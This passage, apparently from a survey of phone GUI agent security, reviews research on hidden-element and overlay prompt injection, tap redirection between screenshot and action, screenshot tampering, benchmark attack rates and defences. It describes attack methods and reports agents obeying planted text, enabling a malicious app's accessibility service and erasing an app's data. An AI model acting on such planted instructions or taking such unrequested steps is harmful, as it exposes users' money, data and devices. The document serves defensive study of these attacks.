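| Altered app guide | Agent's internal planning context | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Average | | 82.2% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 15.0% |

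Most of these attacks used text that a user could see, so the averages are weak evidence about hidden content. The hidden element is the relevant case. It used essentially the same command as the notification and the two overlays, but it worked more often than any of them in MobileRun, with both models. This may be because the user had asked for a summary of the app, which made the command part of the material the agent was supposed to read. But the notification task also asked the agent to read the planted content, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

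Adding a screenshot did not help against the hidden element. Across both models, MobileRun followed the hidden command in 16 of 20 trials with the tree alone and in 16 of 20 with a screenshot added. The screenshot could have revealed that the command was not on the screen, but the agent evidently did not compare it with the tree. Across all nine attacks, screenshots had mixed effects. With Gemma, they lowered the average success rate of attacks on MobileRun from 89% to 62% when the agent planned in a separate step, but raised it from 85% to 90% when the agent acted directly.

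The researchers conclude that Mobile-Use appears more robust than MobileRun overall. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because Mobile-Use did not face the altered guide and always had screenshots. The closest comparison is with MobileRun using planning and screenshots. With Gemma, the eight shared attacks succeeded less often against MobileRun than against Mobile-Use (57.5% versus 75%), but with Qwen they succeeded more often (45% versus 15%).

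An attack could also influence an agent without achieving its aim. In Mobile-Use with Qwen, the hidden command affected the agent's plan and led to an unauthorised step in four of five trials, but the agent reported the build number in only two. Each Mobile-Use figure in the table comes from just five trials, and the researchers warn that settings pages left open by earlier runs may have made some attacks easier.

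### The proposed remedies

*Not an A11y* recommends that agents record each element's source app, its place in the interface and whether the user can see it. Text from web pages, notifications or notes should count as information and not change the plan unless the user has authorised it. If the agent is about to open the settings while summarising a note, a separate check should compare that step with the original request or ask the user. Any goal derived from planted text should remain marked as untrusted when one component of the agent passes it to another. The researchers also suggest comparing the accessibility tree with the screenshot. They tested none of these measures.

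The check on unrelated steps is probably the most useful, since it would have caught every attempt to fetch the build number, no matter how the command arrived. It would be less effective against an attack that stays within the app and resembles the task. Comparing the tree with the screenshot addresses hidden elements more directly, but it would raise false alarms, because honest developers also add text that only screen readers use, such as descriptions of images and icons.

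Android does not supply all the information about sources that these remedies need. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) examined the accessibility data for web pages shown inside apps. The researchers put a distinct marker in each document, including one embedded in another, to recognise its text in the data. The fields they inspected named the app that displayed the text but not the web address it came from, although the browser had that address. An agent could therefore tell that a sentence came from Chrome, but not whether it came from a bank's page or an advertisement embedded in that page.

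### A display that only the agent uses

Doubao can work on a virtual display while the user looks at something else, and Zou and colleagues exploited this. They installed a malicious helper app and asked Doubao to open Gmail and summarise recent messages. The helper tracked the agent's task and, when Gmail opened on the virtual display, showed a false Gmail notice there saying that the connection was slow and the agent had to refresh the page.

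Doubao treated the notice as part of the task and pressed the button. The notice did not appear when a person opened Gmail on the main display. The researchers say the helper could redirect the tap to a hidden action, such as confirming a subscription or turning on data collection. Their screenshots end with Doubao waiting for the page to load and do not show such an action. The researchers describe a single demonstration and give no success rate.

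The helper needed both the overlay and accessibility permissions, so it could have read the user's email without the agent. Using the agent helps hide the attack, because the agent does the tapping on a display that the user is probably not watching.

Gemini also works out of sight. Google says that it runs apps in a "secure, virtual window" and that people can keep using their phones in the meantime, which makes close supervision difficult. The user has to open the live view, which Android Authority explains is a copy of the agent's display. The Doubao demonstration does not show whether another app could draw in Gemini's window.

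### What a watching user can still catch

A user who cannot see a hidden instruction may still see its effects. For example, someone watching MobileRun summarise a shopping list could notice it leave the notes app and open the phone's settings. But they would have to be paying attention at that moment and recognise that the step was unnecessary.

People often miss problems even when everything is visible. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the manipulations, but participants tended to follow the agent's actions and overlook the rest of the page. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident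 even when they missed defects in its work.

Both studies were done on computers and didn't involve hidden instructions, so they don't measure how often phone users would miss one. A hidden instruction should be harder to catch, because the user sees only the agent's response to it. In the Doubao demonstration, that response was a tap on a refresh button, which would look like an ordinary step to anyone who hadn't seen the notice.

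## Screens that change between the look and the tap

A phone agent can read a genuine screen correctly, choose the right button and still press something harmful, because the screen can change while the model is working. The check-to-use gap is the time between the agent's look at the screen and its action. The phone receives only a position to touch, so the tap lands on whatever is there when the gap ends. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" flaw, meaning that a program acts on the result of a check after the thing it checked has changed.

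Suppose the agent has written a message to Maria and decides to tap "Send". Before it taps, a phone call comes in and puts an "Answer" button in the same place, so the agent answers the call. Unlike a transparent overlay, the call was not there when the agent took its screenshot, so reading the screenshot more carefully would not have helped.

### Where the time goes

*PastForward* (2026) timed 17 tasks in four apps on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, with the model running on the phone. An average action took about 11 seconds:

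| Seconds since the screenshot | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent has its picture of the screen |
| 0 to 2.6 | The model processes the picture and the task |
| 2.6 to 8.6 | The model writes its answer, which names the action |
| 8.6 | The program sends the tap |
| 8.6 to 11.1 | The app responds, and the agent gets its next picture |

The gap between the look and the tap is the first 8.6 seconds, and nearly all of it is the model's working time. A screenshot took only about a quarter to half a second in the desktop test environments that *cua-speedrun* (2026) profiled. The two-second pause after every action in those environments slows the agent down but does not widen the gap, because it comes after the tap.

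*Zero-Permission Manipulation* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the look and the tap on five open-source phone agents. Average gaps ranged from 4.2 seconds for AutoGLM on its fastest task to 15.4 seconds for Mobile-Agent-v3 on its slowest. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) found an average gap of 6.5 seconds when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a desktop computer. *MobileExplorer* (2026) reports that a model running on the phone needed tens of seconds for each step.

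Newer systems are shortening the gap. The desktop agent in *UI-Mate* (2026) had a median model time of 2.1 seconds, and *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) cut the model's time per step by up to 85%. An 85% cut would shorten the 8.6-second gap to 1.3 seconds.

This would make accidents much rarer. Suppose something unexpected appears on the screen at random, on average once every ten minutes. For a task with 20 actions and a gap of g seconds, the chance that at least one change falls inside a gap is 1 − e^(−20g/600). That is about 25% with a gap of 8.6 seconds and 4% with a gap of 1.3 seconds. A deliberate attack would be much less affected, because a malicious program can choose when to change the screen. Xu notes that opening a new window takes only tens of milliseconds.

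### A list that would not stand still

Zou and colleagues saw Doubao fail in this way with no attacker involved. They gave it a task that required choosing a nearby Bluetooth device. The list of devices kept refreshing, and Doubao waited indefinitely for the page to settle before acting.

Zou and colleagues also describe agents that acted at once but tapped empty space or the wrong target because a list had moved while the model was working. If the user is sharing a photo, a tap on the wrong row could offer the photo to a stranger's device.

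The researchers do not say how often either failure occurred. But Doubao's routine tasks took more than seven minutes on average in its standard mode and about eight and a half in its more powerful one, which is ample time for a call or pop-up to interrupt or a page to expire.

### Redirecting a tap on purpose

Qian and colleagues turned this kind of accident into an attack they call action rebinding. In their example, a user asks an agent to write a note in an app that an attacker controls. The app shows an ordinary button for creating a note. While the model is working, the app uses Android to open a shopping app whose "Purchase" button is in the same position. The agent then taps where it saw the notes button and buys the item.

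Neither app has to show a forged screen. Apps normally open other apps to show a map or a web page, and doing so needs no special permission. The malicious app cannot press "Purchase" itself, so it gets the agent to press it with the agent's own privileges. Without an agent, this attacker could do very little, so the result is stronger evidence about agents than attacks that need the accessibility permission.

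A rule that the agent must stop before paying might not help either. The rule works only if the agent recognizes that its next tap will make a payment, and here it mistakes the tap for one that creates a note.

For the attack to work, the user has to install the malicious app and then give the agent a task in it. The attacker also has to know where the target button is on that kind of phone and roughly how long the agent takes to tap after looking at the screen. Qian and colleagues argue that an attacker could learn both on a similar phone. Their timings support the second point, since MobiAgent's average gap was between 5.5 and 5.6 seconds on all three tasks they measured.

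The position may be harder to get right. In a related desktop attack, Xu waited until the agent had taken its screenshot, then made a window appear over the part of an order button where Claude Opus 4.6 usually clicked. The window caught all 45 of Claude's clicks, but only 57.8% of GPT-4o's and none of Qwen3.6-plus's, because those models clicked slightly lower. An attacker who knew which model the agent used could move the window to match. This is easier on a phone, where attackers can draw their own button exactly where they want the tap.

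### Six agents, 15 tasks

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on Android 15. Five used Qwen3-VL-Plus, and the sixth, AutoGLM, used its own model. The 15 harmful tasks included sending a text message, installing an app, deleting files and making a purchase. Eight tasks needed one redirected tap, and seven needed several.

In a separate test, the researchers showed the agents a dialog for confirming the deletion of files. The malicious app's earlier screen had nothing to do with deletion in one version of the test, and made deletion seem like part of the task in the other.

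| Agent | Average gap, by task (seconds) | Harmful tasks completed | Confirmed deletion, unrelated screen before | Confirmed deletion, preparatory screen before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 11.0–15.4 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 11.0–12.0 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 9.9–11.2 | 14 of 14 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| MobiAgent | 5.5–5.6 | 13 of 14 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
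| AutoGLM | 4.2–5.2 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AppAgent | not measured | 10 of 15 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The column for completed tasks shows whether the attack worked on each task, not how often. Qian and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for single redirected taps, but they don't give the number of trials. That rate measures only where the tap landed, and a harmful task can still fail afterwards. AutoGLM, for example, did not finish removing an app, which requires a confirmation after the first tap.

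The agents with shorter gaps were still vulnerable, since even four seconds is enough time to switch apps. Using the accessibility tree did not protect agents from a redirected tap either. Droidrun and AppAgent use it to find a button, but they then tap the position of the button's centre, where another app may be showing by then.

Attacks that needed several taps relied on the agent trying again after a redirected tap. The agent takes a new screenshot, sees that it is in the wrong app and usually goes back to retry, which gives the malicious app another tap to redirect. Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun and MobiAgent returned every time, but mobile-use and AutoGLM did so in only 45.7% of trials.

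The chance of success falls quickly when an attack needs several steps. AutoGLM pressed the attacker's intended button in 90% of trials. If the steps are independent, an attack that needs three taps and two returns would succeed with a probability of 0.9³ × 0.457², or about 15%. The researchers say they could improve on this by using a notification to lead the agent back, but they give no success rate for it. An app needs permission to post notifications, so this version of the attack is not quite "zero-permission".

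When the malicious app redirected agents to Android's accessibility settings, they often went on to turn on the accessibility service for that app, apparently because they treated this as a required step in the notes task. Qian and colleagues do not report how often this happened. This behavior may be their most serious finding, because an app that began with no special permissions could then read and operate other apps long after the agent had finished.

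Restricting agents to a list of permitted apps made the attack easier. The agents treated the unexpected app as an error and took the most direct route back to the malicious app, which was on the list. The restriction evidently influenced the agents' next decision but did not block the tap. A limit that Android enforced at the moment of the tap could work better.

Malware scanners offered little protection. None of the 67 engines on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners at once, flagged the malicious app, which is unsurprising because the app contains no code that attacks anything. Another tool, MobSF, rated the app's request to post notifications as dangerous, but many harmless apps make the same request.

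### What the agents' own checks caught

Without preparation, the agents refused to confirm the deletion in 59 of 60 trials. They noticed that the dialog had nothing to do with writing a note and tried to leave. With preparation, they confirmed the deletion in 34 of 60. Ten trials per agent with one kind of dialog are too few to rank the agents reliably, but the overall difference is far too large to be due to chance.

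Confirmation dialogs therefore help against redirected taps. The agent gets to look at the screen again, so the attacker has to get the model to confirm the action as well as get the timing right. But the dialog appears only after the first tap has landed, which may be too late if that tap sends a text message.

Qian and colleagues conclude that new defences must ensure that the context stays the same between the agent's look and its action, but they do not propose a specific remedy. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) found the same problem to be widespread among ten open-source agents that use web browsers. It also reported that checking for changes just before each action blocked the attacks it demonstrated.

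### Pop-ups that arrive just before the tap

In AgentScan, Wu and colleagues tested a simpler interruption. After an agent had decided where to tap, but a few milliseconds before it tapped, their app showed a pop-up styled like a notification. The attack succeeded if the agent tapped the pop-up, which opened a page the researchers controlled.

The attack worked in all ten trials on seven of the nine agents: the five open frameworks and commercial agents B and C. Agents A and D resisted it.

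Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A last check of the screen before the tap would explain agent D's results, because it would reveal a visible pop-up but not the transparent window, which caught agent D's taps in every trial. Agent B's results are harder to explain, because it resisted the transparent window but the pop-up attack worked every time. If agent B had asked Android to press a particular element regardless of what lay on top, the pop-up should have failed too.

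The researchers ran the test themselves, so they could time the pop-up precisely. A real attacker usually couldn't tell when the model had made its decision, but might not need to. With the timings from *PastForward*, the gap takes up 77% of each step, so a pop-up that appeared at a random moment would fall inside it about three times out of four. It would also have to cover the right spot and stay on the screen until the tap. If it appeared outside the gap, the agent's next screenshot would include it, and the agent would have a chance to avoid it.

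People make the same mistake when a notification slides down just as they reach for a button. But they usually tap within a fraction of a second of looking, and they can see the new screen as soon as they tap. An agent in these tests had to wait for its next screenshot, and for the model to interpret it, before it could detect the change.

### Changing the picture before the model sees it

A second, much shorter gap occurs earlier in the step. Many agents that run from a computer save the screenshot as a file on the phone and then copy it to the computer. An app with access to shared files can alter the screenshot before the agent copies it. The phone's screen does not change, so a user watching it would see nothing wrong.

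Zhang and colleagues measured this gap over 100 consecutive trials. It ranged from 50 to 500 milliseconds and averaged about 210. The longest times came from Mobile-Agent-v3, whose code pauses for half a second between saving the file and collecting it. Removing that pause would be sensible but probably not enough, because AppAgent and Open-AutoGLM, which have no such pause, were still vulnerable with gaps of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

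The attack succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on AppAgent and in all 20 on AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM. As in the tests with faint text, a trial counted as a success if the model read the inserted text or recognised an inserted icon, even if the agent did not act on it.

In a separate demonstration, AppAgent acted on a tampered picture. Some frameworks also handled the model's output unsafely, which let the harm spread from the phone to the computer controlling it.

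MobA, the fifth agent, was not exposed to the tampering because it sends the screenshot straight to the computer without saving a file on the phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend this design, and other agents could adopt it without changing their models. Agents built into the phone don't need to pass screenshots through shared files, so this weakness probably matters little for products such as Gemini and Doubao. Even an untampered screenshot can be out of date by the time the agent taps, so sending it directly does not close the check-to-use gap.

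## How often attacks succeed in tests

Most of the experiments described so far tested one attack at a time, and success rates ranged from zero to 100%. Someone deciding whether to use a phone agent would probably prefer one overall figure. Four benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases that researchers can run on different agents) come closest to providing one, because each combines several kinds of attack.

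*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) planted instructions in text messages and social media posts as part of a wider test of whether agents avoid harm. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a framework called AgentHazard to change text inside apps and make agents tap the wrong thing, leave the app or stop working. The older texts in *MIRAGE* and *MobileProbe* come from AgentHazard. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) interrupted agents with fake dialogs and text messages. *MobileWorldSafety* (August 2026) placed instructions in emails, web pages, posts, files and the output of software tools.

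All four ran their live tests on emulators, which are programs that run Android on a computer.

| | MobileSafetyBench | Hijacking JARVIS | GhostEI-Bench | MobileWorldSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Send messages and publish posts, knowing the format of the agent's prompt | Publish text that apps display, such as posts and product descriptions | Draw over other apps at a chosen moment and open a ready-written text message | Send messages, publish posts and web pages, supply files and tool output |
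| Number of cases | 50 injection cases, from 10 scenarios | 58 live tasks and 840 screenshot tasks, with over 3,000 attack variants | 110, including 75 with fake dialogs or messages | 142 |
| Live phone or screenshots | Live emulator | Both | Live emulator | Live emulator |
| Models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 on 10 cases | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek R1 and others | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five others | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four others |
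| What the researchers counted | Defences: the agent refuses, asks the user, or finishes only the user's task | The agent takes the action that the planted text calls for | The agent follows the attack fully or partly | The agent follows the attack fully or partly |
| Judge | A program | A program | A language model | A program, with a language model for unclear cases |
| Main results | 3, 8 and 15 defences in 50 cases | 28.8% on average for hand-written attacks in live tests | 16.4% for GPT-5, 40% to 56% for the rest | 40.4% to 66.9% |

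### Why the rates cannot be ranked

GPT-4o appears in three of the benchmarks, with different results. Hand-written attacks in the live part of Hijacking JARVIS misled it 17% to 34% of the time, depending on which agent program used it. In GhostEI-Bench, the rate was 50% with one program and 55% with another. In MobileSafetyBench, it resisted only 3 of 50 attacks, so up to 94% may have succeeded. The model was much the same each time, so most of the difference must come from the tests.

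One reason is that the tests give attackers different powers. Chen and colleagues installed a helper app that could show a fake dialog just as the agent was about to enter sensitive data. A real malicious app would need the overlay permission and a way to know what the agent was doing. The attacker in MobileSafetyBench has no software on the phone but knows how the agent's prompt is laid out. The planted messages imitate that layout and falsely state that the user has consented. A stranger would have to study the agent before writing such messages.

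Some of the test settings are also less realistic than others. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can publish text only through normal channels, but their live apps include an expense tracker and a music player, where strangers can rarely publish anything. Their screenshots of commercial apps such as Twitter and YouTube fit the assumption better. *MobileWorldSafety* simplified some tasks so that agents would reach the planted text more often. This is sensible for studying how agents respond, but it makes them more likely to encounter an attack than in the original tasks.

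Attack success rates depend heavily on whether partial successes count. In GhostEI-Bench, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had a success rate of 50%, which would fall to 22% if only complete successes counted. In MobileWorldSafety, the same change would lower the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 47.5% to 33.3%.

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent takes a single wrong action, which may be as harmless as returning to the home screen. But their definition could miss serious damage. In one run, they asked an agent to delete a particular recipe and planted text claiming that the task was impossible. The agent decided that the app was broken, opened Android's settings and erased all the app's data, including every other recipe. The text was apparently meant to make the agent give up, so this run might not count as a successful attack.

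Lee and colleagues counted defences instead of successful attacks. An agent that got lost and used up its 15 steps would count as failing to defend, even though it had not carried out the attack. The 94% for GPT-4o is therefore an upper limit on the attack success rate. The 50 cases are also less varied than they sound, because the researchers made 40 of them by translating the original ten or applying known tricks for getting round a model's restrictions.

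Studies also differ in which cases they leave out. GPT-5 followed 12 of the 110 attacks in GhostEI-Bench, or 10.9%. The paper reports 16.4% because it excludes 37 cases in which the agent failed for unrelated reasons. The higher figure better shows how the model responds to attacks when the agent is otherwise working. The lower figure is closer to what a user of that agent would experience, although part of the protection comes from the agent not working.

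The 110 cases also include some that are not attacks by an outsider. In 24 of them the user asks for something harmful, and in 11 the agent has to handle sensitive information already on the phone. Chen and colleagues break down the results by type of case for four models, but not for GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's lead may therefore come from refusing harmful requests, which would not help against a fake dialog.

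Using language models as judges is a smaller problem. In GhostEI-Bench, a human expert agreed with the judge on 93.6% of GPT-4o's runs, and using the expert's labels would have changed the overall rate by only 1.5 percentage points. In *MobileWorldSafety*, humans and the judge agreed on 92.1% of 76 unclear cases.

### Stronger models

Within one benchmark, the attacks and definitions are at least the same for every model. *MobileWorldSafety* gives enough detail to separate agents that resisted the planted text from agents that never reached it:

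| Model | Cases in which it reached the text | Followed it fully | Followed it partly | Published rate | Share of all 142 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 76 | 11 | 66.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 59 | 5 | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 46 | 12 | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 40 | 17 | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 39 | 8 | 44.3% | 33.1% |
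| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 29 | 7 | 40.4% | 25.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at reaching the planted text and also the most likely to follow it. MAI-UI-8B, a small model trained to operate phones, had the lowest rate of following the text but failed to reach it in 53 cases. The researchers conclude that more capable agents may be exposed to more attacks. That is probably true, but it cannot by itself explain Gemini 3 Pro's higher rate, because the published rate excludes cases in which the agent never reached the text.

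GhostEI-Bench gives the opposite result. GPT-5 completed the most tasks (56.4%) and had the lowest attack success rate. Attacks succeeded in 12 of 73 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 27%, still well below the next-lowest measured rate of 40%. A chat version of GPT-5 had a rate of 41.7%, so models with similar names can behave very differently. The two benchmarks together suggest that more capable models are not consistently more or less resistant to attacks.

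With about 120 cases per model, most of the other gaps between models, such as those between Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could easily be due to chance. The agent program also seems to matter less than one might expect. Adding planning, memory and error recovery to Qwen3.5 left its rate almost unchanged, at 52.3%.

An overall rate can also hide a particular weakness. In *MobileWorldSafety*, attacks that could cost the user money worked much better on Gemini 3 Pro than on the other models. Instructions in emails and text messages worked well on all four general-purpose models, possibly because a message addressed to the user seems to carry some authority. Instructions in the output of software tools worked least often on all six models.

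Published tests lag behind the newest models. *MobileInject* (2026), an emulator study from October, includes Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and *MobileProbe* used Gemini 3.1 Pro in November. Neither these results nor the four benchmarks show how the flagship models released in late 2026 would perform.

### Pictures or text

Liu and colleagues used their fixed screenshots to compare three kinds of input: a text description from the screen's element tree, the picture alone, and both together. They altered the picture and the tree in the same way, so comparing the two would not have exposed the attack. The rates below show how often each model chose the action the planted text called for.

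| Model | Text only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

All three models were easier to mislead with a picture than with text, and easiest with both. Pictures also made them better at ordinary tasks, so removing the pictures would reduce accuracy somewhat. Without an attack, GPT-4o chose the right action 62.5% of the time from text and 72.6% from pictures.

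The researchers suggest that models accept visual input more readily than text, but they did not test this explanation. They also used a different agent program for each kind of input, so the programs may account for part of the gap. The same three programs ranked in a similar order in the live tests. With GPT-4o, hand-written attacks misled the text-based program 22.2% of the time, the picture-based one 30.1% and the one with both inputs 34.1%. But SeeAct, another program that uses both, had the lowest rate with GPT-4o, at 17.0%.

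Adding screenshots also had mixed effects in *Not an A11y*, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that text is safer. The choice of model mattered at least as much in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with text and screenshots was harder to mislead than GPT-4o with text alone.

### More reasoning before acting

Extra reasoning helped a lot when the risk came from the user's own request. Lee and colleagues found that o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, refused or asked for consent in 61% of high-risk tasks, compared with 7% for GPT-4o with the same basic instructions. But o1 resisted planted instructions in only 2 of 10 cases, and GPT-4o in none. o1 also took about 18 seconds per step, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o, which would give the screen more time to change before each tap.

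A run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests why reasoning may not help with planted text. The researchers had told the model to write down any safety concerns before choosing an action. The model read a message in which a stranger ordered a share sale and falsely claimed that the user had consented. It noted that a financial transaction needed care, but then cited the claimed consent as a reason for lower risk and opened the trading app.

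Models can also recognise a risk and still fail to avoid it. When asked directly about the risky material in ordinary tasks, GPT-4o identified the danger 92% of the time, but as an agent it avoided the harm in only 36% of the same tasks. The figures were 92% and 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 80% and 82% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which showed no such gap. These tasks involved risks such as private data and biased decisions, so the gap could differ for planted instructions.

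Later results are mixed. In GhostEI-Bench, turning on explicit reasoning left the attack rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.0% and reduced the share of tasks it completed from 50.0% to 40.9%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack rate rose from 55.1% to 60.0%. When agents reviewed their own work, the rate fell from 54.9% to 48.8% for GPT-4o and from 41.7% to 34.6% for the chat version of GPT-5. Each figure is based on only about 80 cases, so none of these changes is clearly larger than chance could produce.

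In *MobileWorldSafety*, reasoning raised the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Flash from 51.2% to 57.9%. The increase came entirely from partial successes, which rose from 4 to 16. The rate of attacks that the agent followed fully fell slightly, from 47.9% to 45.2%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning version tried to reconcile the planted instruction with the user's task in cases where the version without reasoning got stuck.

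### From test results to a user's risk

A perfect score in a small test is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an agent resists ten attacks out of ten. If each attack has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

In several AgentScan tests, an attack failed in all ten trials. For example, commercial agents A, B and C never tapped the forged buttons in ten trials each. At 95% confidence, the true success rate in such a test could still be as high as about 26%. At that rate, an attacker with ten more attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 2% or more at the same confidence would take 149 trials without a success.

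Even 2% may be too high for an agent that often meets planted text. Over 50 independent exposures, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

An exposure here means an encounter with an attack, not just any message or web page. Real exposures are also unlikely to be fully independent. At one extreme, 2% of planted texts might work every time and the rest never. A user whose agent read the same text 50 times would then face a risk of only 2%, but if the agent read 50 different texts chosen at random, the risk would again be about 64%.

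A user's actual risk also depends on how often the agent encounters attacks in ordinary use. None of the four benchmarks measures this, because the researchers planted the attacks themselves. An agent that only reorders groceries from one shop probably encounters far fewer attacks than one that reads every incoming email.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can test different texts on the same agent beforehand and send only the one that works best. A benchmark's average success rate then understates the risk, because it includes weaker attacks that the attacker would not use.

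Success rates can vary widely with the type of attack. Hand-written attacks in Hijacking JARVIS succeeded 28.8% of the time on average, but those that tried to make the agent end its task succeeded 43.1% of the time. In a smaller test of 18 tasks with GPT-4o, planted texts that called for a wrong tap had a success rate of 38.9%. Showing five copies instead of one reduced this to 33.3%. Combining texts with three different aims raised it to 83.3%, perhaps partly because the agent had three ways to go wrong.

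Fixed attacks can also become outdated. When *MobileProbe* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, templates from AgentHazard and GhostEI-Bench succeeded in only 6.8% of tasks, while its adapted attacks succeeded in 85.1%. The gap was partly because the templates fitted the new tasks badly. A developer who ran only the old templates could easily conclude that the agent was fairly safe.

Developers can also train their models on the cases in a published benchmark. A model's score may then improve even if the model is no better at resisting new attacks. Keeping some cases secret and letting testers revise their attacks for each agent would each help.

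### Use outside laboratories

There is little public evidence of attacks on phone agents in ordinary use. In July 2026, Zhang said his team knew of no real-world use of its techniques, and SafeBreach's notification attack on Gemini had no known victims.

One likely reason is that there were few suitable targets. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested are open-source tools for developers. An attacker would generally need to have a malicious app on the phone while debugging was on and the agent was performing a task. The study did not cover assistants built into ordinary phones, such as Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi.

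It is unclear how many people use the open-source tools. Open-AutoGLM had more than 25,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars measure interest better than use. The tool's set-up guide tells users to turn on debugging and install a special keyboard app. According to The Hacker News, following the guide creates every condition the measured attacks need except the malicious app.

Attacks may also happen without anyone reporting them. None of the five projects had published a security policy, and Zhang said their maintainers had not answered the team's private emails. The weaknesses had no entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and were still in the projects' main code on 17 July. Users may not notice an attack if the agent also finishes the task they gave it.

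Zhang made this statement before Doubao's consumer release in September and Gemini's expansion to more countries in November. Both give attackers more potential victims, so the lack of known attacks in July is weak evidence about the risk to current users.

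## Defences for agents that use the screen

A developer who keeps the screen as the agent's interface can still add checks when the agent opens an app, when it takes a screenshot, when the model chooses an action and just before the agent taps. Checks that don't use a model usually need little computation, but each stops only a few attacks. Checks that evaluate the model's choices cover more attacks but block some legitimate tasks.

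### Which app is in front

Zhang and colleagues recommend that an agent keep a list of the apps each task should need and compare the app in the foreground before and after every action. If an unexpected app appears, the agent should take a new screenshot and reconsider. If the list pairs each package name with a signing certificate, as Google's list for Gemini does, the agent can also refuse counterfeit apps at launch. The check should also expose the copied WeChat login page, because a different app displayed it.

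The check also has to run immediately before each tap or text entry, because a comparison made afterwards is too late if the agent has just typed a password or sent a message. It is fast because it needs no model. It misses overlays and planted messages, since the genuine app is still in the foreground.

The main drawback of a list of allowed apps is that it can block legitimate switches between apps. A booking app may open a browser for the login and a separate app for the payment, and the task will stop if the list omits either. The program that sends the taps also has to enforce the list, because restricting only the model's choices made action rebinding easier.

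### Protecting and cleaning the picture

Sending the screenshot straight to the computer, as MobA does, prevents other apps from altering a saved file and does not reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. It does not protect against a screen that was already deceptive when the agent captured it.

For faint text, Zhang and colleagues suggest raising the contrast of each screenshot, which makes the text either obvious or unreadable. This helps by itself only when the text becomes unreadable. The model could already read the faint text, so making it obvious helps only if a separate check then looks for it.

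Cleaning screenshots also fails against planted text that anyone can read. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with shopping, food and travel apps, where an agent has to choose one item from several. Each attack planted text in an item's title or picture, and succeeded if the agent chose that item but had not chosen it without the text. Adding visual noise to the screenshots lowered the attack success rate from 52.2% to 41.3% in one set-up but raised it from 45.8% to 60.0% in another. Compression and resizing were similarly inconsistent. All three can blur the prices and ratings that the agent needs to choose well, while leaving a large planted title readable.

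Comparing the screenshot with the accessibility tree is more useful against hidden elements and buttons that exist only as an image, but not against planted messages or forgeries that match in both. *Not an A11y* treats the tree itself as untrusted, so a mismatch does not show which source to believe. The agent then has to stop or ask the user, even if the mismatch is harmless.

### Filters, warnings and training

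A filter can check the screen for planted instructions before the agent's model acts on it. In *DIBench*, a detector based on Qwen3-VL-32B flagged 97.0% of screens with text telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions, and 99.7% of those that combined several injection techniques. It flagged none of the clean screens, but it caught only 18.2% of the simplest planted texts, which used none of these techniques.

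The simplest texts were also less effective, so that figure understates the detector's benefit. With AppAgent and Qwen2.5-VL, the combined texts succeeded 45.8% of the time and the simplest ones 15.4%. If the detector is equally likely to flag successful and unsuccessful attacks, it would reduce these rates to about 0.1% and 13%. An attacker would then switch to the simplest texts, so the best success rate would fall from 45.8% to about 13%. For Mobile-Agent-v2 with Qwen3-VL, the same calculation gives a fall from 42.8% to about 25%. These reductions are worthwhile, but an attacker who wrote new texts to evade the detector could probably do better.

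Giving the detector the agent's plan as well as the screenshot lowered the share of combined texts it caught to between 60% and 77%, depending on the agent and model. A plan that already treats the planted item as a sensible choice may make the text seem less suspicious.

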